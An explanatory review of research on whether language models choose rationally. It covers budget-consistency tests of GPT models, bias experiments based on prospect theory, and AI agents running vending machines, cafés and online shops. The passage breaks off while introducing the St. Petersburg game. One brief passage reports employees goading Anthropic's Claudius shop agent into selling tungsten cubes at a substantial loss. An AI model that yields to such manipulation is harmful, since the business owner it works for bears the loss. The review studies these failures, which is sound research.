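# Economic rationality of language models: choice experiments compared with running a business

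## What counts as economic rationality, and where has it been tested?

Economic rationality means choosing as if to maximise one stable goal, given correct beliefs and a limited budget. Economics usually starts by assuming it, and since 2023 researchers have been testing how well it describes large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that an OpenAI model divided budgets more consistently than human subjects did on the same tasks. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed 15 small online businesses that much newer models had run with real money, all at a loss.

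These results are compatible. "Rational" can mean that a chooser makes consistent decisions, reads odds and evidence correctly, or reaches the goal it is supposed to reach. The budget test measured consistency. The results from the 15 businesses show whether the models reached a goal, which depends on much more than consistency.

### Three meanings of rationality

The simplest case is the textbook consumer. In the standard model, as Reusens, Goethals and Martens summarise it in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a consumer with income a who faces prices p picks the bundle of goods x with the highest utility U(x) among those they can afford (px ≤ a). Utility is a number for how highly the chooser ranks an outcome. The model puts almost no restriction on tastes, so someone who spends the whole budget on tomatoes can be as rational as someone who buys only meat.

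Suppose a person can take either $45 for certain or a ticket with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The ticket's expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. Someone who cares only about average winnings therefore takes the ticket.

Many people would take the $45, and economists do not count this as a mistake. They explain it with expected utility, which replaces each payoff in the expected-value sum with how much the chooser values it. If that value grows with the square root of the money, the sure payment is worth √45, or about 6.7, while the ticket is worth 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. Someone with these values is risk-averse, meaning willing to give up some expected value for certainty, and would swap the ticket for any sure sum above $25.

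Chen and colleagues describe attitudes to risk with the function u(z) = z^ρ/ρ, in which 1 − ρ measures relative risk aversion. A chooser with ρ = 1 considers only expected value, and ρ = 0.5 gives the same ranking as the square root. In the choice between $45 and the ticket, a chooser takes the sure payment once ρ falls below about 0.87, so a slight risk aversion of about 0.13 is enough to justify turning the ticket down.

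Either answer is defensible, so it takes more than one choice to show that a chooser is irrational. Suppose the person prefers $45 to the ticket, but also prefers the ticket to a sure $50. No utility function in which more money is better fits both choices. Avoiding such contradictions is called **consistency**, and economists test for it using revealed preference, where they infer what a chooser values from what it picks when it could have afforded other options. Chen and colleagues checked for contradictions with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and used Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) to score from 0 to 1 how nearly a set of choices satisfies it. The method needs only prices and choices, not assumptions about what goes on inside the chooser, and researchers had already used it on children, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

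A consistent chooser can still be wrong about the world. Someone who wrongly believes that a lottery ticket with a $100 prize wins nine times in ten may pay up to $90 for it without contradicting themselves. **Correct handling of odds and evidence** is therefore a separate requirement. It is mostly arithmetic in a lottery with printed odds, but a shopkeeper must work out from a few weeks of sales whether a slow Tuesday was due to a high price, bad weather or chance.

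**Success in reaching a goal** is the meaning that matters to a business owner. Someone other than the decision-maker has usually set the goal, so the decision-maker's own tastes no longer settle which choice is rational. Suppose the owner wants as much money as possible by the end of the year, and the choice between $45 and the ticket comes up every day. Always taking the $45 brings in $16,425. Always taking the ticket brings in $18,250 on average, and if the draws are independent, it beats the sure payments about 97% of the time. Caution was a matter of taste in a single choice, but here it costs the owner about $1,825. If the business needed $45 every day to avoid bankruptcy, though, the cautious policy would be the right one. The best choice depends on how the decisions are linked, which a one-off question leaves out.

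In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where researchers try to recover a chooser's preferences and beliefs from data, with a "control culture" in engineering, where they typically take the objective as given and look for a way to achieve it. The budget tests of language models come from the inference tradition, while the business simulations look much more like control problems, so a good result means something different in each.

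Some definitions span more than one of these categories. Reusens and colleagues cite four axioms for a rational agent: grounding in information, logical consistency, indifference to irrelevant context, and the ability to rank preferences. The first concerns evidence and the other three concern consistency in a broad sense, so an agent could satisfy all four and still go bankrupt.

A classic argument for consistency is that contradictory preferences can lose money. Someone who prefers a ticket to $50, but prefers $45 to the ticket, will buy it for $50 and sell it back for $45, losing $5 each time. Economists call this a money pump. The argument gives a business good reason to avoid contradictory choices, but a business can also be consistent in pursuing the wrong goal, like a shopkeeper who always sells below cost to please customers. *Business Arena* (2026), which tested AI sellers in a simulated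 marketplace, found that models with similar final wealth could differ in how they interpreted market evidence and how reliably they acted on that interpretation. Their final balances alone would not have shown this difference.

### Why economists began testing language models

Economists' first question about language models was whether they could stand in for people. In 2023 John Horton, an economist at MIT, proposed treating them as simulated economic subjects. The current version of the proposal, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* by Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), compares language models to *Homo economicus*, the idealised rational human of economic theory. Economists give *Homo economicus* money, information and preferences, then deduce what it would do. Horton and colleagues give a language model, which they call *Homo silicus*, the same things in a prompt,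 then run the scenario to see what it does.

Horton and colleagues base their case for these simulations on the models' training text, which contains a huge record of people shopping, bargaining and complaining about prices, along with much of the published social science about such behaviour. One scenario, from a 1986 survey by Kahneman and colleagues, has a hardware store raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the human respondents called this unfair or very unfair. GPT-4 always gave one of those two answers when the prompt assigned it left-leaning politics, and it judged the increase more leniently when the prompt made it a conservative or a libertarian. The simulations took minutes and cost next to nothing, which is a large part of their appeal. Horton and colleagues still want human data to confirm what the simulations suggest.

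They also say that they aim to understand humans, and that studying the models' own behaviour is a different line of research. The two aims can conflict. A model that always took the option with the higher expected value would do well on many tests of rationality but be a poor substitute for people, who often take the $45.

Later in 2023, Chen and colleagues carried out what they describe as the first study of the economic rationality of GPT itself. The question has since become practical too, because someone who lets a model make a purchase or run a shop needs to know whether it will choose well for them. Reusens and colleagues point out that people are starting to let models buy things for them, and cite a McKinsey estimate that such purchases could reach $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide by 2030.

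### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model can take part in a choice experiment on its own, because the experiment requires only text input and output. The researcher writes the options, prices and odds into a prompt and records the model's answer.

To run a business, a language model has to act, so developers place it in a loop. A program sends the model a system prompt, the standing instructions that set out its role and goal, and a list of tools for tasks such as sending an e-mail, searching the web or changing a price. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model then uses the longer text to write its next request. A language model in such a loop is called an agent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, built an agent called Claudius to run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose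 what to stock, set prices and messaged customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack.

The system prompt sets many of the goals that an agent's tastes would set in the textbook model. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes Claudius's prompt, which included the task of generating profits from the machine and a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It also included rough storage limits of about 10 products per slot and an instruction not to order far beyond them.

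Memory is the harder part, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and a long-running business soon produces more than will fit. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending business, one year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so the program around the model must drop older material. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates an online seller, protects only the system prompt and a one-sentence opening message from being dropped, so anything else may be lost during the year.

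Agents get around the limit by keeping notes. Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for recording information such as balances and projected cash flow, because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the context window. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 kept rewriting a memo that served as its ledger. The memo contained what the model owed and was owed, by date, along with a cash forecast and a to-do list for the next day.

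An agent without adequate notes can lose track of its own decisions. Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm, which ended up with 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Landymore reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected earlier orders had dropped out of the context window. Her explanation is plausible but untested.

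A test of rationality measures something different when the agent has to rely on memory. In a choice experiment, the researcher gives the model every relevant price. Three months into running a business, the agent sees mainly what it has written down or thinks to look up. If its notes are wrong, it may choose sensibly for a situation that no longer exists.

### The three settings

Most of the evidence comes from choice experiments, simulated businesses and field deployments. In a choice experiment, the researcher writes out the options and the model responds once or a few times. Chen and colleagues, for instance, asked the model to split 100 points between two goods at stated prices. They set no target such as profit and asked only for the "solutions that you like most".

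A simulated business is a software environment in which an agent makes linked decisions over weeks or months of simulated time. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. It has to find suppliers online, negotiate by e-mail, stock the machine and set prices, while demand shifts with the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to overcharge the agent or change a deal after agreeing to it. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The system prompt states explicitly that the goal is the bank balance after one year.

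Other simulations use the same basic design for different kinds of business. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has the agent run a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent has 34 tools, and its score is the cash left at the end. E-Commerce Bench lets the agent open up to four online stores and also scores the final balance.

Field deployments replace the simulated customers and suppliers with real ones. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. Agents made all the business decisions, and people could restock the machines for a fee. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Make Me a Million-Bench, in which each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a web browser. The agents also had to come up with the business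 ideas.

| | Choice experiment | Simulated business | Field deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the options? | The researcher, in the prompt | The agent searches for them within the simulator's rules | The agent searches for them in an open market |
| Are the odds given? | Usually | No; the agent must learn demand and supplier behaviour | No; and real demand may be too thin to learn from |
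| Is the goal stated? | Often not | Yes, usually as one final sum of money | Yes, but sometimes alongside other aims |
| How many linked decisions? | None or a few | Hundreds or thousands | Open-ended, over days or months |
| Do others try to exploit the agent? | No | In some simulations | Yes, in some deployments |
| How is success scored? | Consistency, or closeness to a benchmark such as expected value | Final cash, net worth or net income | Real profit or loss |

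Several entries for field deployments need qualification. The stated goal can be mixed, as with Mona, which Landymore says was instructed to run a profitable café and to be friendly and easygoing. These goals can easily conflict, and the instructions did not specify how much profit to give up for friendliness. Exploitation also occurred in practice, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts how employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

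A real shop differs from a choice experiment in many ways at once. When a model does well in the experiment and badly in the shop, the cause could be unknown odds, lost notes, a vague goal, a dishonest supplier or a bad location, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. Simulations help because their designers can hold some of these factors fixed, for example by stating the goal exactly and giving every model the same market.

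The two kinds of test are also scored differently. A CCEI has a maximum of 1, which means that the choices satisfy GARP perfectly, but a bank balance has no maximum and can only be judged against a benchmark. For Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page compares the models' results with that figure. Profit also depends on whether the cost of running the model is counted. Faisal notes that the losses in Make Me a Million-Bench exclude computing costs. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that on many days the bill for the model's text processing matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

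## Do models divide a budget consistently?

Language models divide a budget consistently on simple tasks, often more consistently than people, but a change of wording or format can make their choices inconsistent. Researchers measure consistency with revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to test a finite list of purchases for consistency, and Hal Varian later gave the test the form economists use today.

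### From purchases to a score

Suppose a shopper spends $100 a week on coffee and tea. In week 1, coffee costs $1 a bag and tea costs $2 a box, and the shopper buys 20 bags of coffee and 40 boxes of tea. In week 2, the prices swap, and the shopper buys 40 bags of coffee and 20 boxes of tea.

| | Cost at week 1 prices | Cost at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 basket (20 coffee, 40 tea) | $100 (bought) | $80 |
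| Week 2 basket (40 coffee, 20 tea) | $80 | $100 (bought) |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket for $80 and spent the other $20 on more of both goods. Buying the week 1 basket instead reveals a preference for it. In week 2 the shopper could have bought the week 1 basket for $80 but didn't, which reveals the opposite preference. If more of each good is better, no stable ranking of baskets fits both choices.

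Suppose a chooser buys basket x₁ at prices p₁, basket x₂ at prices p₂, and so on. Basket x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₂ if x₂ would have cost no more than x₁ at prices p₁. If x₂ is also directly revealed preferred to x₃, then x₁ is revealed preferred to x₃ through a chain. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is violated if x₁ is revealed preferred to x₃, directly or through a chain, but the chooser bought x₃ when x₁ was strictly cheaper. With two goods, checking every pair of choices is enough to detect any violation. With three or more, the choices can form a cycle that violates GARP even though no two of them conflict.

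Afriat's theorem connects this rule to utility. It states that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function would produce them. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) The proof turns the search for a utility function into a set of inequalities. Each basket t gets a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ for what an extra dollar was worth at the time, and every pair of baskets s and t must satisfy

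uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of s at prices pₜ − cost of t at prices pₜ).

For the shopper, week 1 gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −20λ₁, and week 2 gives u₁ − u₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no utility function fits the shopper's choices.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, choices that satisfy GARP are consistent with maximising some utility function, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that no further test of the same choices could show otherwise. A pass does not identify the utility function, since many usually fit the same choices.

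GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a contradiction worth one cent counts as much as one worth $20. The CCEI measures how large the contradictions are by testing the same choices against a smaller, hypothetical budget. A rejected basket counts as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the chooser spent, and the score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. At e = 0.9, the shopper's hypothetical budget is $90, which is more than the $80 the rejected basket cost in each week, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, the budget is $80. The rejected basket is then no longer strictly cheaper than the budget in either week, so the contradiction disappears and the shopper's CCEI is 0.8.

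Economists often interpret such a score as the share of the budget wasted, in this case up to 20%. A trader running a money pump could collect this waste by buying each basket in the week when it costs $80 and selling it to the shopper for $100 the next week.

The CCEI can be 1 despite a GARP violation if one week's basket would have cost exactly the other week's budget. If the shopper had bought 33⅓ units of each good in week 2, that basket would also have cost exactly $100 in week 1, while the week 1 basket would still have cost only $80 in week 2. This violates GARP, but the slightest cut to the week 1 budget removes the comparison, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the chooser always spends the whole budget.

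### GPT-3.5 and 10,000 decisions

Chen and colleagues applied the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision-maker and gave it 25 tasks in a row, each with 100 points to divide at new exchange rates. In the risk tasks, it divided the points between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. In the time tasks, it divided them between money today and money in a month, in the social tasks between money for itself and money for a stranger, and in the food tasks between meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each of the four sets of 25 tasks 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and randomly assigned them to the standard tasks or to one of two variants.

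| Tasks | Average CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Average CCEI, people | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | People with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95% | 61% |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89% | 79% |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81% | 52% |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92% | 43% |

The averages make the gap between the model and the people look smaller than it is, because even careless choosers score well above zero. The study's figures imply that simulated subjects who divided their points at random averaged about 0.72. The gap is clearer in the shares with no violation, especially in the food tasks.

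A model could pass a consistency test by ignoring prices and always buying the same thing, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether it bought less of a good as its relative price rose. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity was between −0.95 and −0.99, where −1 means that relative quantity always falls as relative price rises. For people, it was between −0.67 and −0.83.

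The researchers then estimated the preferences behind the choices. For risk they used the function from the previous section, u(z) = z^ρ/ρ, and added a weight α on the better of the two outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser who believes the stated odds has α = 0.5. The estimate was 0.508 for GPT-3.5 and 0.618 for people, so people gave the better outcome more weight than its odds justified. The model was also somewhat less risk-averse, with a ρ of 0.488 compared with 0.335 for people. In the social tasks, where α is the weight on one's own payoff, the estimate was 0.735 for people and 0.512 for the model, so the model gave a stranger's payoff almost as much weight as its own.

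The model's estimates changed little with the subject. Its α stayed between 0.501 and 0.512 and its ρ between 0.466 and 0.520, whether it was dividing points between two payment dates or between meat and tomatoes. If both were exactly 0.5, the formula would reduce to dividing the points in proportion to the two exchange rates. One of the study's sample answers does exactly that. When a point was worth 80 cents to the model or 20 cents to the stranger, the model proposed 80 points for itself and 20 for the stranger.

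Chen and colleagues did not investigate what produced the choices, so the rule is a conjecture. Anyone who follows it in every task never violates GARP, so it would explain the high scores without any weighing of tastes. It would also explain why the 100 runs resembled one another. When the researchers built artificial subjects by mixing decisions from different runs, only 8% to 26% of them violated GARP, depending on the type of task, compared with at least 95% of those built from different people's decisions. The 100 runs are therefore closer to one subject tested 100 times than to 100 subjects.

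Consistency depended on how the tasks presented prices. The standard tasks gave the return on one point. When a variant with the same budgets instead gave the number of points needed for a return of one dollar, the average CCEI fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.894 for food and 0.698 for social tasks. The social average was slightly below the average for random choices. In the risk tasks, the correlation with prices almost vanished, going from −0.984 to −0.053. The model did not apply the new rates consistently in its choices, even though it had correctly converted them into dollars in the comprehension questions.

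A second variant replaced free division with a list of 11 options, and the averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People also became less consistent under both variants, but their drop was smaller. Telling the model its age, sex or education level made no difference, and neither did raising its temperature, which controls how random its output is.

### The 2025 replication

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and social tasks on four newer models. Two of the original researchers, Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong, took part. Two of the models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were leading models at the time. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small enough to run on a good home computer.

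In the main, multi-turn version, the researchers asked the 25 questions one at a time and included the earlier questions and answers with each new one. In a single-turn version, they put all 25 into one prompt. In a third version, the model picked from 21 listed options instead of naming its own split. Each cell shows the average CCEI for risk tasks, then for social tasks.

| Model | Multi-turn | Single-turn | Listed options |
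|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

The two large models were almost perfectly consistent in every version, including the list format in which GPT-3.5 had done poorly. The small models needed the dialogue format to be consistent. With all the questions in one prompt, Qwen's score for risk dropped to 0.739, not far above the score for random choices in the 2023 tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives a model less support for reasoning in sequence. A small model in a dialogue may instead be copying the pattern of its earlier answers, which would raise its score whether or not the pattern was good.

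Wang and colleagues also assigned the models personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant change in the CCEI. In separate games about sharing money and taking risks, the same personas changed the models' behaviour in over a third of the comparisons. A persona can therefore shift a model's apparent tastes without significantly changing its consistency. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles reduced compliance with GARP.

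There appears to be no published GARP budget test of a model released in 2026, and Andrews's August 2026 summary of the evidence mentions none. The closest recent work, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), ran six related checks, such as whether preferences are transitive. Newer models would probably pass the same tasks, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already scored close to 1, which leaves almost no room to show an improvement.

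### How hard is the test to pass?

A high score means little if almost anyone would get it. Economists call the chance that random choices would fail a test its power. The coffee and tea example has very little power. A shopper who splits the money at random each week is inconsistent only if, in both weeks, they spend less than a third of it on whichever good is cheaper that week. The chance of that is ⅓ × ⅓, so random choices pass eight times out of nine.

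More budgets make the test harder, because each new choice can conflict with any earlier one. With 25 choices, there are 300 pairs that could conflict. When Chen and colleagues simulated random choosers on their 25 tasks, 99.9% violated GARP at least once, so random choice does not explain GPT-3.5's results.

Crawford and Tian (2026) show in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that random choices are more likely to pass the test when there are more goods. In their example with two budgets, about 82% of all possible pairs of choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three. For a fixed number of budgets, the share that passes approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Two choices contradict each other only if each basket is weighted heavily enough towards goods that are cheaper at the other set of prices, and random spending spread over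 many goods rarely is.

Two goods thus make a fairly demanding test for a short experiment. The task is still simple in another way, because a model has only two numbers to compare and any longer cycle in its preferences must include a direct contradiction between two choices. Andrews suggests richer tests with many more questions, which are easy to put to a model but would exhaust a person. Crawford and Tian's result implies that a test with more goods would need those extra questions just to keep its power.

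Choices were much less consistent in an experiment with five dimensions and 160 rounds. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models from 2024 or earlier how far they agreed with five moral statements, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each round offered up to 100 combinations of answers, designed so that moving one answer left less room to move the others, much as spending on one good leaves less for the rest. No model satisfied GARP fully. Seven had a CCEI above that of 95% of random datasets, compared with about two expected by chance.

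The design may explain part of this failure. Seror notes that each list held only a sample of the possible combinations, so the combination a consistent chooser wanted might be missing. Some models also picked the first option every time, which amounts to choosing at random because the lists were in random order. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that near-perfect scores on two-good budgets carry over to more complicated trade-offs.

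### Why consistent choices can earn little

A test that reliably detects random choices can still miss simple rules, because a rule can pass on any number of budgets without serving the chooser well. In one of the risk tasks, for example, each point returns $1 if asset A pays and $0.50 if asset B pays, with a 50% chance of each. The table shows four rules that a chooser might follow in every task, whatever the rates, all of which satisfy GARP.

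| Rule | Points on A and B | Possible payoffs | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the asset with the higher rate | 100 and 0 | $100 or $0 | $50.00 |
| Points in proportion to the rates | 66.7 and 33.3 | $66.67 or $16.67 | $41.67 |
| Always an even split | 50 and 50 | $50 or $25 | $37.50 |
| Everything on asset B | 0 and 100 | $0 or $50 | $25.00 |

The even split gives up a quarter of the best expected payoff but still earns a perfect CCEI. Risk aversion could justify this choice. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of the payoff (ρ = 0 in the function that Chen and colleagues used) would split the points evenly at any rates, because the guaranteed $25 is worth more to them than the chance of a larger prize. The proportional rule is optimal for someone with square-root utility. The preferences that the researchers estimated for GPT-3.5 imply an expected payoff of about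 $42 in this task. Choosing this way was not a mistake, since the prompt asked for the solutions it liked most.

No attitude to risk can justify the last rule for someone who wants money, because putting everything on A gives the same 50% chance of a prize twice as large. The rule still passes GARP because GARP treats dollars from A and dollars from B as two different goods, and a person may want only one of them. Stricter tests check whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility for money could explain all the choices. Andrews found no published study that had applied such a test to a language model, and warns that even a model that passed could have terrible beliefs and a terrible goal.

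For an owner who wants the highest average profit, the even split is a mistake too. It costs $12.50 each time the task comes up, even if a model chooses it consistently.

Chen and colleagues note that economists have linked people's consistency scores to income, occupation and wealth, so the CCEI might be a sign of the abilities that make money even if it does not measure profit. That link may not extend to language models. People who divide budgets consistently may also be good at comparing suppliers or keeping accounts, and those skills could explain their greater wealth. A model can earn a near-perfect score by using a formula to split 100 points, and the tasks do not test the other skills.

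## Do models weigh odds and payoffs correctly, or repeat human biases?

Large language models from 2023 and 2024 answered most textbook probability questions correctly, but often repeated human patterns when choosing between gambles. Newer models calculate expected values well but can still make choices that contradict each other. In a test of 28 models released up to April 2026, at least 12 offered more money for a worse gamble than for a better one. Tests of bias mainly measure whether models handle odds and evidence correctly, though several also detect inconsistency.

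### The biases behind the tests

Most of these tests use questions from experiments on people. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A framing effect occurs when someone's choice changes because the same outcomes are worded differently. People also tend to overweight small probabilities, which makes both lottery tickets and insurance attractive. Anchoring occurs when an initial number, even an irrelevant one, shifts a later estimate toward it.

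Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the first three into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. In expected utility, what matters is the chooser's final wealth. In prospect theory, what matters is the change x from a reference point, usually what the person already has:

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses.

An exponent a below 1 makes each extra dollar matter less, whether won or lost, and a λ above 1 represents loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated a at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than the actual probabilities for rare events.

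One of their best-known experiments has two parts. In the first, people receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, they receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss to lose $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final outcomes, $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the first part and the coin toss in the second.

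The formula reproduces this switch even without the decision weights. The value of the sure $500 is 500^0.88, or about 237, which is higher than the toss's value of half of 1,000^0.88, or about 218. With losses, both values become negative, so the toss has the higher value. No utility function for final wealth strictly favours the sure sum in one part and the toss in the other.

### Sixteen questions for twelve models

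In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put 16 such questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. They asked each model each question 100 times. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to loss, delay and unknown odds. The other ten concerned beliefs and covered errors such as trusting a small sample as much as a large one, or expecting tails after a run of heads.

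They sorted every answer into one of three groups. A rational answer matched expected utility and correct use of probabilities, a human-like answer was irrational in the way most people's answers are, and anything else counted as "other". In the two-part problem above, the rational answer was to take the sure sum both times, and the human-like answer was to switch between the sure sum and the coin toss. Taking the coin toss both times counted as "other", although someone who enjoys risk could consistently choose that way, so the "rational" label included a mild assumption about attitudes to risk.

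The table counts the questions on which a clear majority of a model's 100 answers fell into one group.

| Model | Preference questions, rational (of 6) | Preference questions, human-like (of 6) | Belief questions, rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

On most questions, a model gave the same answer nearly every time. GPT-4 gave the human-like answer to the two-part problem in all 100 trials, but it also gave the rational answer to the loss-aversion question in all 100. Prospect theory predicts the human answer to both, so it fits only some of GPT-4's answers. All four models always preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people usually do.

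Newer and larger models answered preference questions less rationally and belief questions more rationally. The newer large models were about 23 percentage points less likely than older models of similar size to give a rational answer on preferences, and 41 points more likely to give one on beliefs. Large models were also 33 points less likely than smaller ones of the same generation to be rational on preferences, and 24 points more likely on beliefs. In Google's Gemini family, the older 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small 1.5 Flash to five, and 1.5 Pro to all ten.

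Compared with OpenAI's models, Gemini models were 23 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally, and Meta's Llama models were 25 points less likely to answer belief questions rationally. These comparisons rest on only 16 questions, so a different selection could change them.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings of answers pushes models towards human-like preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct probabilities, but they did not test either idea. A model might also repeat a memorized answer without working it out, since the questions are famous and the correct answers to the belief questions have been in print for decades.

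A forecasting task avoided that problem by using freshly generated data. The researchers showed six models charts of random series in which each value was a fraction ρ of the previous one, plus noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 100, the next forecast should be 20. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher, so they expect a good month to last longer than it will. The three smaller models made the same mistake. The three larger ones were close to correct one step ahead but overestimated persistence five steps ahead. Giving the larger models the equation behind the series made their one-step forecasts worse, whereas similar information had made no difference to people's forecasts.

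Attempts to correct the biases had little success. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 on questions about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not raise it further on the three questions about prospect theory. In another version, the researchers added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of rational answers to those three questions fell by 29 percentage points, and the share of human-like answers rose by 20.

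### Copying what people are said to prefer

That last result suggests that describing a bias to a model can lead the model to copy it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, so that the models could not have learned anything about them in training. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, that the currencies had the same value but that people preferred one of them, for instance choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas.

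The models then chose between a lottery and a sure payment. The lottery always paid 10 units, with a 50% chance of each currency, and the sure payment was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. When the sure payment was 10 units of the popular currency, taking it gave up no value, and 37.5% of the runs followed the human preference and took it. When it was 5 units, taking it gave up half the value, and the share fell to 17%.

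Following the crowd can be sensible when it requires no sacrifice, since people may know of an advantage that the prompt leaves out. A second experiment ruled out this justification by telling the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, a choice anyone who valued the two equally would make. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In every run, GPT-4o treated these choices in its written answer as evidence that people liked Tenits better.

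The researchers next tested loss aversion with coin tosses that paid $6 on a win and cost between $2 and $7 on a loss. They told the models about an invented experiment in which people had been either loss-averse or eager to gamble, then asked the models to accept or reject the same bets. Qwen's estimated loss aversion (λ) was 1.74 after the loss-averse description and about 0.93 after the eager one. GPT-4o's moved less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. Changing the size of the invented experiment from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference, although a sample of 43 is much weaker evidence about people in general.

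Showing the models real research had a similar effect. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper in the prompt. It rose to 1.79 with the abstract of a review that put the human average at 1.96, and was 1.04 with the abstract of a review, co-authored by Yechiam, that found hardly any loss aversion. But the prompt told the models to answer "using only the information provided", which a model could reasonably have taken as a request to answer like the people in the paper. The result is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the currency experiments.

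GPT-4o copied the described human behaviour less when it had to accept or reject each coin toss in one combined answer. The description then affected only its choice on the bet with equal gains and losses, where copying did not lower the expected payoff. Seeing the bets side by side may make it harder to accept one and reject a better one.

### A game with an infinite expected value

Both of those studies used models that were at least two years old by late 2026. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle from the 18th century. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on.

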